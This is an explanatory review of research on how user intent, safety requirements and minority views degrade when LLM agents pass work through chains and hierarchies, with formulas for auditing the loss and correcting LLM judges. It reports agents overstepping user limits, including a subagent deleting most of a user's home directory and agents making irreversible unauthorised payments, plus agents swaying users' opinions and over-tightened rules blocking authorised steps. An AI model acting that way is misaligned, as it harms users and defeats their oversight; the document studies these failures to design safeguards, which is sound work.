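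*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on preference questions without a determined answer. The models did much worse on these than on matching questions with one, and in several settings they almost never recognised that the answer was open. When comparing bundles of items, all four nearly always chose the bundle with the single highest-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the alternative contained 20. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption.

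This error is systematic, so an agent that made it would repeatedly favour one prized item over several useful ones. Its user would get a definite choice with plausible reasons and might never learn that the agent had guessed.

Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped in some tasks, but it also led Claude to choose it when the preferences were enough to settle the question. Letting the models write programs didn't help with bundles, because they built the same assumption into the code. Models also differ in the direction of their errors. When Hosseini and colleagues supplied an incomplete set of comparisons instead of a ranking, GPT-5.2 was too quick to conclude that two items could not be compared, and missed answers that followed from the comparisons it had been given.

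### Trust in an agent one helped to design

An obvious remedy is to have people help build their own agents, so that they can correct misunderstandings. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this for home energy decisions with 12 people in Britain. An LLM wrote a description of each person from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, the person edited the description, compared the agent's answers with their own on three scenarios, and helped refine the agent where the answers differed. Later, the person and the agent separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

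Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But on the new scenarios, agreement between people and their agents ranged from nearly complete to almost none. People sometimes answered that they neither supported nor opposed a proposal, but the agents never did, and they expressed strong views more often. One proposal was to slow electric-car charging when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person against. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents wrote about benefits to the electricity grid.

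Participants couldn't see this pattern because each knew only their own agent. The agents were most accurate on questions where most people gave the same answer, which is where a personal description matters least. During the interviews, participants mostly saw agents that already agreed with them or that they had just corrected, so they had good reason to be impressed. Fell suggests that they also valued the agents more because they had helped make them, and that they took general statements as personal ones. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds.

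A change of mind can be a benefit if the agent has helped the person think. But it makes agreement between agent and user a poor test of how faithfully the agent represents the user's views, because the agent can produce that agreement by persuading the user. People's views on unfamiliar topics also vary from day to day, so some of the mismatches may not be errors by the agents.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine", but the study had no comparison group of people who received an agent without helping to design it. The study therefore shows that people can trust an agent more than its accuracy justifies, but does not show that taking part caused the trust. Fell proposes several safeguards, including limiting an agent to decisions on which it has demonstrably matched its user. This requires test questions that the agent has not seen and that the user answers first. An agent that passed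 such a test on heating would need a separate test before it managed the user's car.

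## What is lost when one model passes a message to the next

Bath and North East Somerset's "summary of summaries" was a short chain, and AI agents that split a long job between them form longer chains.

Researchers study this loss using transmission chains, a version of the children's game of telephone that psychologists have run with people since the 1930s. One model rewrites a text, the next rewrites that version without seeing the original, and so on. Researchers then compare the last version with the original to see what was lost and whether the losses were biased in one direction.

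### Why different texts end up alike

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,800 chains of 50 steps. The chains started from 20 texts written by people, and each used copies of one of six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Every copy in a chain got the same instruction, which was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. Software scored each version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

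The researchers were looking for attractors, an idea they borrowed from research on how human culture changes. An attractor is a state towards which texts drift whatever their starting point. To find one, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its starting score:

final score = *a* + *s* × starting score

The slope *s* shows how much of the original difference between two texts survives. If *s* is 1, texts that start five points apart also end five points apart. If *s* is 0, all texts end with the same score, and nobody could infer the original's score from the last version. For slopes between 0 and 1, the attractor's strength is 1 − *s* and its position is *a* / (1 − *s*), the one score that the chain leaves unchanged.

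Suppose reading difficulty is the number of years of schooling a reader needs, *a* is 6 and *s* is 0.25. A text that needs 4 years comes out needing 7, and one that needs 16 comes out needing 10, so the gap shrinks from 12 years to 3. The attractor is at 6 / (1 − 0.25) = 8 years, and a second chain would bring the two texts to 7.75 and 8.5.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors, falling quickly to almost zero in nearly all chains, while texts kept more of their original differences in the other three properties. Texts converged most when models were asked to continue them and least when models were asked to rephrase them. Rephrasing largely preserved how positive a text was.

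In a public consultation, an insult can be the clearest sign that someone is furious, so removing it may hide how strongly they feel. Perez and colleagues didn't test whether other signs of strong feeling remained when the rudeness disappeared.

The effect of one step often did not predict the effect of many. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. Models also drifted in different directions, with GPT-3.5 shortening texts on average and GPT-4o mini lengthening them. These models are all old, so the positions of their attractors are weak evidence about current models, but the method still works for any model.

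### Which details disappear first

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to find out which parts of a text last longest. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 details in it. They then ran 100 chains of 100 steps, in which each model had to share "the important parts" with the next.

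On average, about nine of the 26 details survived, or 34%. These were mainly details central to the story, such as names, the place and the cost. Quotations, hedges and evidence such as the council's vote and the results of a residents' poll were soon lost. The poll had found 62% in favour of the plan, 27% against and 11% undecided. Someone reading the last version would probably learn who was involved and what the plan would cost, but not how many residents opposed it.

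Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the text barely changed. The chain lost about 1% of the remaining details per step when averaged over all 100 steps, but about 5% per step over the first 20. A consultation with three or four layers falls within those early steps, so an average from a long experiment would understate its losses. Ghafouri and Ferrara also had a model rewrite the final text for a human reader. The rewrite recovered almost none of the lost details, as expected, because the model had never seen the article.

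The instruction to share the important parts invites omissions, so the missing 66% isn't an error rate. The consistent pattern in what was dropped is more worrying. In further experiments with the same instruction, texts that started with different levels of certainty, emotion and balance all moved towards moderate confidence, muted emotion and an analytical structure. When a text contained competing arguments, the strong ones survived and weaker but valid ones disappeared.

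People who read the final versions remembered the facts less well and saw less balance between viewpoints than people who read the originals, yet they rated them as more credible and polished. Readers' confidence in a summary is therefore a poor test of whether a chain of models has preserved its content, just as users' satisfaction was a poor test of their bargaining agents.

### Translation chains and the instruction to be accurate

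Losses are easier to measure in translation, because a text translated into another language and back should keep its meaning. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translated passages from news articles, book summaries and film scripts into another language and back 100 times. Another LLM then split each English version into separate claims and checked them against the original.

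Chains that went through French, German or Dutch kept most of the facts, and chains through Thai lost the most. On news articles, Llama's rate of factual loss was more than four times as high through Thai as through French. In one article, a lorry driver was fined after his load fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine, and after 50 rounds the bus had received $50,000 in compensation.

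More complicated chains did worse. When two models translated each text from English through French, Thai, Chinese and German and back to English, only about 5% of claims matched the original after ten rounds (50 translations), and 4% after 100 rounds. Nearly all the loss came early, as in the library experiment.

The paper describes distortion as unavoidable, but one of its tests suggests that it can be small. LLMs normally choose words with some randomness, which developers can adjust. With almost no randomness, Llama's accuracy on 30 articles translated through French fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. More restrictive translation instructions also preserved more facts. Current models are far stronger than the two tested, so the paper's rates of loss may not apply to them. If the pattern across languages persists, though, a resident's comment in Thai would lose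 more in translation than one in French.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of simulated AI societies first posted in 2025, isolates the effect of asking for accuracy. It repeats an earlier telephone game in which 15 copies of GPT-3.5 passed a message along a chain. The repeat used 100 chains for each of three instructions: the original one to relay the message "as accurately as possible", one simply to relay it, and one to be as inaccurate as possible.

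The message's meaning decayed significantly faster when the model wasn't asked to be accurate. Chains without that request did not clearly differ from chains told to be inaccurate. The two may still differ, since chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one only about 8% of the time. GPT-3.5 is also very old, and a current model may relay messages carefully without being asked. Still, a request for accuracy is easy to add, so anyone who designs a chain of summaries might as well include one at every step.

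### A requirement that no longer binds

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) points out that most chain studies use translation or social content rather than facts from a task with checkable answers. When agents pass work to one another, what matters is how the next agent uses the text.

A note can mention a requirement without making it binding, as with the shopkeeper's condition about the school crossing. The next agent may then act before anyone has met the requirement. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this loss "constraint drift" when the requirement concerns safety.

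Sun and colleagues, whose example of a missing security approval appeared earlier, measured how often this happens. Their experiment had three stages:

1. A reviewing agent reads the full record and identifies a requirement that nobody has met, such as approval to export customer data.
2. A model writes the hand-off, the note from which the next agent will work.
3. Another agent, which sees the note but not the full policy, chooses an action from a list. Some actions are forbidden until somebody meets the requirement.

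The reviewer identified the requirement correctly in all 1,296 cases of the main experiment, so any later failure came from the note or from the agent that acted on it. A complete note contained an instruction to stop, the unmet condition, the person or body who could resolve it, and a safe alternative. The researchers counted a requirement as weakened if the note presented it as a minor caveat, postponed it or left out essential parts.

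| How the requirement reached the acting agent | Weakened in the note | Agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 25.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary hand-off | 100% | 54.2% |
| Summary that kept the note's set fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Multi-step compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |

The light summary and the ordinary hand-off come from a smaller experiment with 48 cases of each. The last three rows come from the main experiment, with 72 or 120 cases each.

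A quarter of the light summaries had weakened the requirement, but someone checking only the agent's actions would have found no problem with any of them. How often the requirement is weakened also doesn't reliably predict how often the agent takes forbidden actions. Multi-step compression weakened the requirement in more notes than leaving the approval to the next agent did, but led to about half as many forbidden actions.

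The researchers then tried two remedies on 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged. Restoring the full requirement cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 0.0%, and agents recognised that the requirement was binding in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%. The second remedy prompted the acting agent to check whether it had permission, without changing the notes. This cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the notes remained damaged. Another agent working from a damaged note without such a check could still make the mistake, and so could an official who read it.

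In a test with new notes, agents chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of cases without any repair. Adding only the unmet condition, such as the missing approval, reduced this only to 73.4%, while adding only the instruction to stop reduced it to zero. For the shopkeeper, the words "nothing should start until" may matter more than "school crossing".

These percentages depend heavily on how Sun and colleagues set up the experiment. They instructed the acting agent to treat the note as authoritative, to stop for an explicit requirement and not to stop for a caveat. A more cautious agent might have asked about the caveat. The tasks were also invented office scenarios with a short list of possible actions. Some versions put pressure on the writer of the note, for example by mentioning a deadline or repeating that the risk was low.

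The results also don't give a rate of loss per step. In the multi-step versions, a single model simulated the whole sequence in one reply, instead of several models passing notes. The versions with more steps also differed in wording and format. If every step lost 25% of requirements, as one light summary did, two steps would leave 56% intact (0.75 × 0.75), but the ordinary hand-off, which simulated two steps, left none intact.

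Results also varied widely by model. Across all versions of the task, including those that passed the requirement on directly, DeepSeek V4 Pro without extended reasoning weakened 70.4% of requirements. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning weakened only 2.9%. With extended reasoning, it weakened 17.6%, so reasoning didn't reliably help. OpenAI and other companies have since released stronger models, which might do better.

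### Whether a user's limits survive delegation

People who give AI agents a job often set limits on it. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a coding agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project folder. The agent passed part of the work to a subagent, which deleted most of the user's home directory.

The MasDrift benchmark tests whether a user's limits survive ordinary delegation, without an attacker or malicious instructions. It contains 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. In one task, the user wants the agents to check pending payments to suppliers and prepare the batch, but to pay nothing without approval. The agents have tools to both prepare and make the payments, so they can overstep the user's limits simply by trying to finish the job.

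The researchers tried nine arrangements of agents in 90,000 runs in total, some with the safeguards described below. In one arrangement, a single agent did everything. In four, between two and eight peers passed work among themselves. The other four were hierarchies, in which supervisors divided the work and passed it down through one to three levels to the agents that used the tools. The table shows averages for five models in runs without safeguards.

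| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peers | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Hierarchy with one level | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Hierarchy with two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Hierarchy with three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The single agent was best at respecting limits, but the one-level hierarchy most often completed the task without exceeding them. It did so on at least 91.2% of tasks (93.9 − 2.7), even if every unauthorised action happened in a completed task. The single agent did so on at most 85.1% of tasks, and the two-level hierarchy on at most 88.3%.

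The best arrangement therefore depends on how much harm an unauthorised action does. In MasDrift, 99% of the forbidden actions were irreversible. A user could reasonably choose the single agent, accepting more unfinished tasks to avoid a wrong payment.

In the records of the runs, more than 70% of the losses of the limit happened at the first hand-off, whether the hierarchy had one level or three. Deeper hierarchies didn't consistently lose the limit more often, but they were more likely to act after losing it. The records therefore don't support the idea, which the table might suggest, that each extra level weakens the limit a little more. Deeper hierarchies also involved more hand-offs and more tool use, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from the effects of these.

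A careful acting agent can avoid unauthorised actions even when a limit on what it may do was lost or weakened earlier in the chain, which makes the loss harder to notice. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, the limit was missing or weaker by the time it reached the acting agent in 44.7% of runs, yet Sol's hierarchies took unauthorised actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol supervised workers running on GPT-5.4 Nano, a cheaper model, that rate rose to 24.9%, which was also higher than the 9.4% for hierarchies made up only of Nano. Companies have a financial reason to mix models this way, and they could miss the problem if they tested each model separately.

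The 44.7% figure is less certain than the counts of unauthorised actions, which software recorded directly. An LLM judge labelled whether a limit had been lost, and its labels matched human labels in 91% of the cases that people checked.

Xu and colleagues tested two safeguards. In the first, a separate agent turned the user's original request into rules, and the system checked every proposed action against them. In the second, each agent passed the rules on with the work and could tighten but never loosen them.

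Checking against the original request reduced unauthorised actions for every model and team tested, and lowered the share of completed tasks by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing the rules along eliminated unauthorised actions but lowered completion by up to 36.3 points. Agents tightened the rules too far when they didn't know what later agents would need, and the system then blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary steps that agents attempted. The user had authorised those steps, so this safeguard also failed to convey what the user wanted.

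### Working from the original record

An experiment on passing on knowledge also supports going back to the source. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text games with hidden rules. One agent played eight rounds of a game and remembered everything. In a chain, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. By the end, the chain did about as well as the single agent had after four rounds.

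To find the cause of the loss, Liu changed one feature of the chain at a time. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm by itself. In another version, each agent still received only a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the full record instead of just the previous note and the latest round. This recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest, although a weaker model benefited less than two stronger ones. The shortness of the notes wasn't the main problem, since the games' designers could state all the rules of any game in 300 characters.

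Most of the loss therefore came from summarising summaries. Liu tried asking the writers to record their evidence, revise the previous note, and keep a list of what they had confirmed, ruled out or left open, but none of these instructions made much difference. Longer notes did help, because they could hold more of the raw observations.

Liu's agents had to discover the rules, whereas the shopkeeper states her condition outright. But sometimes a comment's importance becomes clear only beside other comments. Suppose five residents mention the school crossing, each in a different batch. A model summarising one batch may drop the comment as a single odd remark. A later model that works from the batch summaries can't detect that five people made the same point. A council could avoid this by having the last model work from the comments themselves, or by keeping a count of even the rarest themes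 outside the summaries.

Outside influence on one model can also spread down a chain. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) used evidence from Taiwan's mass recall campaign of 2025. Three commercial LLMs in turn judged whether voters should recall an official, and each passed only its position and a reason to the next. The researchers showed some of the models a small, coordinated set of real social media comments. Models varied fourfold in how far the comments moved them, but the effect further down the chain depended on the workflow rather than on the models in it.

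### When the person changes their mind

An exact copy of someone's first request can misrepresent them if their wishes have since changed. Suppose a shopkeeper objects to a crossing, then withdraws her objection when the council agrees to move it. An agent that keeps pressing the objection is repeating her original message accurately but has failed to notice that it is out of date. In a transmission chain, by contrast, the person's wishes stay the same while the text changes.

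*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced IntentFlux, a benchmark for intent drift, in which a user's request changes within a single conversation. A simulated user gradually revealed tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and maths problems, replacing some details and withdrawing some requirements along the way. The final request matched the original task, so the researchers could compare an agent's answer with the one it gave when it received the whole request at once.

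On 125 test tasks, eight models fully solved 58 to 64% when they received the final request directly. After conversations with the most changes to the request, they solved 18 to 26%. The length of the conversations doesn't fully explain the drop. In a control test, the user gave the final request at the start and then kept confirming that nothing had changed. The models' average score was 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for a single message and 0.47 for a conversation of the same length with changes.

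The effect varied between tasks. In an earlier test, a single model's score on one set of programming problems fell from 0.58 to 0.27 as the number of changes grew, but its score on tasks that required calling the right software function rose slightly. On the function tasks, the agents often identified a new value but put it in the wrong place, so not every mistake came from following an old wish.

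Summarising the conversation didn't reliably help. Agents scored 0.37 without a summary, and 0.35 and 0.39 with two existing methods of shortening the history. A summary can keep both the old detail and its replacement without making clear which one is current. Zhang and colleagues instead had a model keep a list of the requirements still in force and update it after every message, which raised the score to 0.47. Simpler recaps that used the same amount of computing did about as well, so the benefit may not come from this kind of list. Even an error-free list raised the score only to 0.55, because the agent could still see the outdated messages.

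In a separate test, agents carried out tasks such as arranging deliveries for a simulated user. Their average score was 0.10 lower when the user changed the request along the way, but the gap disappeared if the user restated the whole request at the end.

Intent drift exposes a weakness in using the original request as a safeguard. The users in MasDrift never change their limits, so the first request is always the right one to check against. With a real user, the same check could enforce a condition they had withdrawn or miss one they added later. A safer system would ask the user to confirm a full restatement of the request after any change, then check every action against the latest confirmed version.

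## How to measure the loss across several layers

Experiments on chains of models range from two steps to 100, so comparing their results requires a formula for how losses build up. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) provides one from economics. It attributes the limits on a company's growth to "control loss", the weakening of a manager's control as messages pass through more levels of staff.

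### How losses multiply

Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. A company with *n* levels has *n* − 1 hand-offs, so if that fraction is α at each one, the company carries out α^(*n* − 1) of what the top manager wants. The fraction can also differ between levels. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example in which 90% of instructions reach a middle manager intact and 95% of those reach the workers intact. The workers then receive 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the original instructions.

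Williamson expected this loss even in a company where everyone had the same aims, because people garble messages when they pass them on. His evidence came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had eighteen people redraw a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version. The last drawing was recognisably a cat. The model also suits LLMs that have no motive to shirk, because it doesn't depend on subordinates being selfish.

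Darapaneni and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents. If each step keeps the user's intent with probability 1 − ε, the share lost after *k* steps is:

1 − (1 − ε)^*k*

With ε = 0.03, a chain loses 14.1% after five steps and 26.3% after ten. The 3% is an illustration, not a measurement.

When losses are small, adding them gives almost the same total loss as the method of multiplying together the fractions that each layer keeps. For five layers that each lose 3%, adding gives 15% and multiplying gives 14%. Some economists have argued that errors in a hierarchy do simply add up, but van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a level can only garble what reached it intact. The choice of method matters when losses are large. If three layers each lose 25%, adding gives a total loss of 75%, and multiplying gives 58%.

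The formula assumes that every step loses the same share, that a loss at one step doesn't affect the chance of loss at the next, and that lost content never comes back. The rate of loss often varies between steps. In the library experiment, a constant rate fitted to the final result would leave 81% of the details after 20 steps, but the measured early rate of about 5% per step would leave only 36%.

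The rate also depends on what people are passing on. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, a study of 215 departments, compared two ways managers control staff. Control over results passed through three levels with fairly little loss, while control over behaviour showed almost no consistency between levels. An auditor should therefore measure the rate for each kind of content at each layer, then multiply the rates across layers.

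Counting surviving parts works for a list of demands, but some preferences are a matter of degree, such as how strongly each resident opposes a bus lane. For these, an auditor can measure attenuation with correlations. If the scores at each layer have a correlation of 0.9 with the scores at the layer before, the correlation between residents' own scores and the final ones is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

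Residents' opinions therefore account for 81% of the variation in scores after one layer (0.9²), but only 53% after three.

This version assumes that each layer's scores depend linearly on the previous layer's scores, and that its errors are unrelated to residents' opinions and to earlier errors. Layers that change text in the same way can break the second assumption. If the first layer removes all insults, an identical second layer has none left to remove and causes no further loss. Correlation also misses any error that is the same for everyone, so an audit has to report the average error as well.

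### What a later layer can recover

The assumption that lost content never comes back rests on a theorem, the data processing inequality. Venkataramanan (2015), in *Channel Coding Converse*, a set of Cambridge lecture slides, sums it up by saying that processing data cannot increase the information it holds about its source. The theorem applies when each layer works only from the previous one's output. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

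information about the comment in the summary ≥ information about the comment in the briefing

If a summary reduces the shopkeeper's objection to "a trader raised concerns", the model that writes the briefing might guess that she mentioned the school crossing, because residents often do. But it would make the same guess if she hadn't, so even a correct guess gives the official no information about what she said.

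The theorem sets a limit but doesn't show how much information a layer loses. A layer can lose no information, and it can make information easier to use, for instance by turning a table into clear prose. The limit no longer holds once a layer has access to the original comments.

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had 21 open models, with up to 24 billion parameters, solve maths problems in several stages. They compared chains in which each stage saw only the previous stage's output with otherwise identical chains in which every stage also saw the original problem. Gemma 3 12B lost the most. Its four-stage chain solved 15.0% of problems without the original and 55.5% with it, compared with 79.5% in a single call.

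Across the tests in which a single call beat the chain by more than five percentage points, showing every stage the original problem recovered a median of 63% of the gap. The longer prompt didn't explain this, since the chain recovered none of the gap when the researchers replaced nearly all the words of the problem with blanks.

The effect of a second look also depended on where in the chain it came. Bu and colleagues built chains in which only one hand-off dropped much information, then showed the problem again to a single stage. On all seven models tested, the second look helped more after the damaging hand-off than before it. On one of the two sets of problems, a second look before the hand-off was slightly worse than none. The theorem suggests why, since anything a stage learns before a bad hand-off still has to pass through it. A council whose summaries drop rare conditions should therefore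 give the original comments to the model that writes the briefing, instead of having the labelling model read them twice.

A better instruction can also prevent much of the loss. In one three-stage chain, the first stage listed a problem's quantities and its question. Telling it to also keep "every relationship stated between them" cut Gemma's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. The shopkeeper's condition is also a relationship, since it makes the start of the bus lane depend on moving the crossing, and a list containing only "bus lane" and "school crossing" would omit it.

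Maths problems have correct answers and can't be solved if one fact is missing, so these losses probably overstate how much an ordinary comment would lose. The models were also small, though Gemma 4 12B, a newer one, still lost 37.0 points.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) argues from the theorem that a single model should do the whole job under ideal conditions. Those conditions, according to *PACE* (2026), are that the single model has the same reasoning budget as the chain and reasons as well over a long text as over a short one. A model that received 60,000 consultation responses at once could easily fail to meet the second condition. Reading them in batches might then preserve more, even though it adds a layer.

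Companies face the same trade-off. A manager with five subordinates can supervise each more closely than a manager with ten, but with five per manager, directing 100 workers takes four levels instead of three. Deciding whether the extra layer helps requires measuring both how much loss closer attention prevents and how much the extra hand-off adds.

### Why an average can hide a lost minority

A chain can convey most comments correctly and still lose much of a minority's support. Take a view held by 20% of residents, so that the odds of a resident holding it are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If each of three layers cuts those odds by a fifth, the result is:

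0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128

Odds of 0.128 correspond to a share of 0.128 / 1.128 = 11.3%. The view's apparent support falls from 20% to 16.7%, then 13.8%, then 11.3%.

In a consultation with 1,000 comments, the chain would report about 113 people with this view instead of 200. If it made no other mistakes, it would convey 91% of all comments correctly but misreport 43% of the minority. Each layer would look more accurate on its own than the whole chain does, with the first getting 97% of the comments right.

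The direction of the errors distorts the reported share. If half of the 87 mistakes had gone the other way, with majority comments counted as minority ones, the share would have stayed at about 20%. An auditor can detect this drift by dividing the odds after each layer by the odds before it. A ratio near 1 means the layer isn't biased towards either side, and a ratio of 0.8 at every layer means the drift compounds.

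Smaller groups are easier to miss. A view held by 2% of people would fall to about 1% under the same three cuts, losing half its support, but a measure averaged over all views would barely reflect the one-point change.

This can happen even if the model is unbiased. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examines the software around AI agents, which shortens search results and other tool output to fit a limit. If the software keeps only the beginning of a text whose parts always come in the same order, it drops the same parts every time. A consultation tool that kept the first 100 words of each comment would tend to lose the conditions that people put at the end.

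### Correcting a faulty judge

An audit of a large consultation has to determine thousands of times whether a point survived, so auditors will probably use an LLM judge for most of it. They can correct the judge's total if people check a sample of the cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts a correction method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The method requires two numbers from the sample: sensitivity, the share of surviving points that the judge marks as surviving, and specificity, the share of lost points that it marks as lost.

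Suppose a summary has lost a condition from 300 of 1,000 comments. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 finds 270 of them. If its specificity is 0.8, it also wrongly reports a loss in 140 of the other 700. It therefore reports 410 losses, or 41%. The correction is:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.41 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.21 / 0.70 = 30%

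Without the correction, this judge would make good chains look worse and bad chains look better. A true loss of 5% would appear as 23.5%, and a true loss of 90% would appear as 83%. The errors cancel out only when the true loss is about 67%.

The human-labelled sample limits the precision of the corrected figure. If people have labelled 100 real losses and 100 other cases, the result is 30% give or take about eight points, however many comments the judge has read. Having people label 200 random comments and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about six points. In this example, the correction is worth using only if the auditor can reuse labels from earlier work. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than human labels alone, which mostly requires a more accurate judge than the one in this example.

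Prediction-powered inference, which works like the correction for voting proxies described earlier, uses the same labels more efficiently. But the gain has a limit. Li credits Dorner, Nastl and Hardt with showing that a judge can multiply the value of human labels by at most:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example it is about 0.65, so the 200 labels give at most the precision of about 350, and the margin of error shrinks from six points to five. Matching the precision of 2,000 labels would take a correlation of about 0.95.

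The gain is often smaller when an auditor compares two systems. In Li's study of web-agent evaluators, the multiplier averaged 1.64 for estimating one agent's success rate and 1.30 for estimating the difference between two agents. Audits rely heavily on such comparisons, for example between a chain with a certain layer and one without it.

All of these corrections can fail, most seriously when the judge's error rates change. With the Rogan–Gladen method, auditors can add extra rare cases to the labelled sample, even if it then contains a higher share of losses than the full set. But the method assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both. Suppose a council switches to a new summariser that also loses 30% of conditions, but writes in a way that lowers the judge's specificity from 0.8 to 0.7. The judge now reports a loss rate of 48% instead of 41%. The old correction turns this into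 40%, so the new summariser appears to lose ten percentage points more than the old one, although both lose 30%. Without the correction, the gap would have been seven points.

Li found this effect in the comparisons of coding agents. Correcting the newer agent's score with error rates from the older one raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5.

A weak judge makes the correction unreliable even when its error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the formula divides by 0.1, so a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. The correction also can't help when a judge finds nothing, because the formula turns a reported rate of zero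 into zero or less. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations handled by AI agents, and human reviewers confirmed 23.

Small samples can leave even the direction of a difference unknown. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled cases for each of two conditions, and the corrected difference between them could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 points.

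Measuring rare events requires especially high specificity. In the study of reviews for *Nature* journals, Kim and colleagues used an LLM to decide whether two criticisms made the same point, and measured its specificity as 0.968. At that rate, it would report matches in about 3% of pairs even if there were none. They corrected for this, but their labelled sample contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so they had to assume that the error rates were the same for such pairs. The human figure is the most sensitive to that assumption because human reviewers rarely made the same point.

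### Using several judges

An auditor can also have three judges vote. If each is wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or when all three do:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 0.0574 + 0.0034 = 6.1%

Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, print this result as 0.057, which leaves out the cases where all three judges err. The slip is small. Their April 2026 review makes a more important point about judges that share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. They estimate the effect of a correlation *r* between errors by moving from the independent result towards the error rate of a single judge:

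0.061 + *r* × (0.15 − 0.061)

With *r* = 0.6, the majority is wrong 11.4% of the time. Three judges then cost three times as much as one and remove only about a quarter of the errors. Li and colleagues describe 0.6 as a plausible worst case. They chose it partly because an earlier study found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. That figure isn't a correlation between the models' errors, because it doesn't show how often both are wrong.

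An auditor can use a labelled sample to measure how often two judges err on the same cases. If each judge errs on 15% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 2% of cases, or four or five in a sample of 200. If both are wrong on about 20, the correlation between their errors is close to 0.6.

Correlation between the judges' errors has the opposite effect when each judge checks something different and every check has to be right. Li and colleagues imagine three judges, each right 85% of the time, that examine a hospital discharge summary for accuracy, safe medication and clear writing in turn. If their errors are independent, at least one judge is wrong about 1 − 0.85³ = 39% of summaries. If they always err on the same summaries, the figure is 15%. The review states that correlation makes the combined error rate worse, but its own formula gives a lower rate than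 independence does, about 19% when the correlation *r* is 0.6.

Judges can add information if they score different qualities. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) used ten judges with separate criteria, such as truthfulness and clarity, to predict ratings of 2,000 answers. The best single judge accounted for 35% of the variation in the ratings, and the average of all ten accounted for 50%. Learning how much weight to give each judge raised this to 58%.

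However, the "people" in that experiment were a language model playing 14 characters, including a child and a professor, so the result may not hold for real raters. The researchers also added faults to the training ratings. The learned system coped fairly well with random noise but did much worse when some raters consistently scored too high or too low, or avoided extreme scores. Adding judges or data doesn't remove a bias in the ratings the system is trained to match.

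### Auditing a three-layer chain

The council's chain has three layers, which label the comments, summarise them and shorten the summary to a briefing. An audit should start with the residents, because a comment may leave out something the resident wanted to say. Before anyone sees the AI's output, the auditor asks a random sample of residents who commented what the official should learn from them, how strongly they feel and whether their support depends on conditions. Comparing their answers with their comments shows what was missing before the AI processed them.

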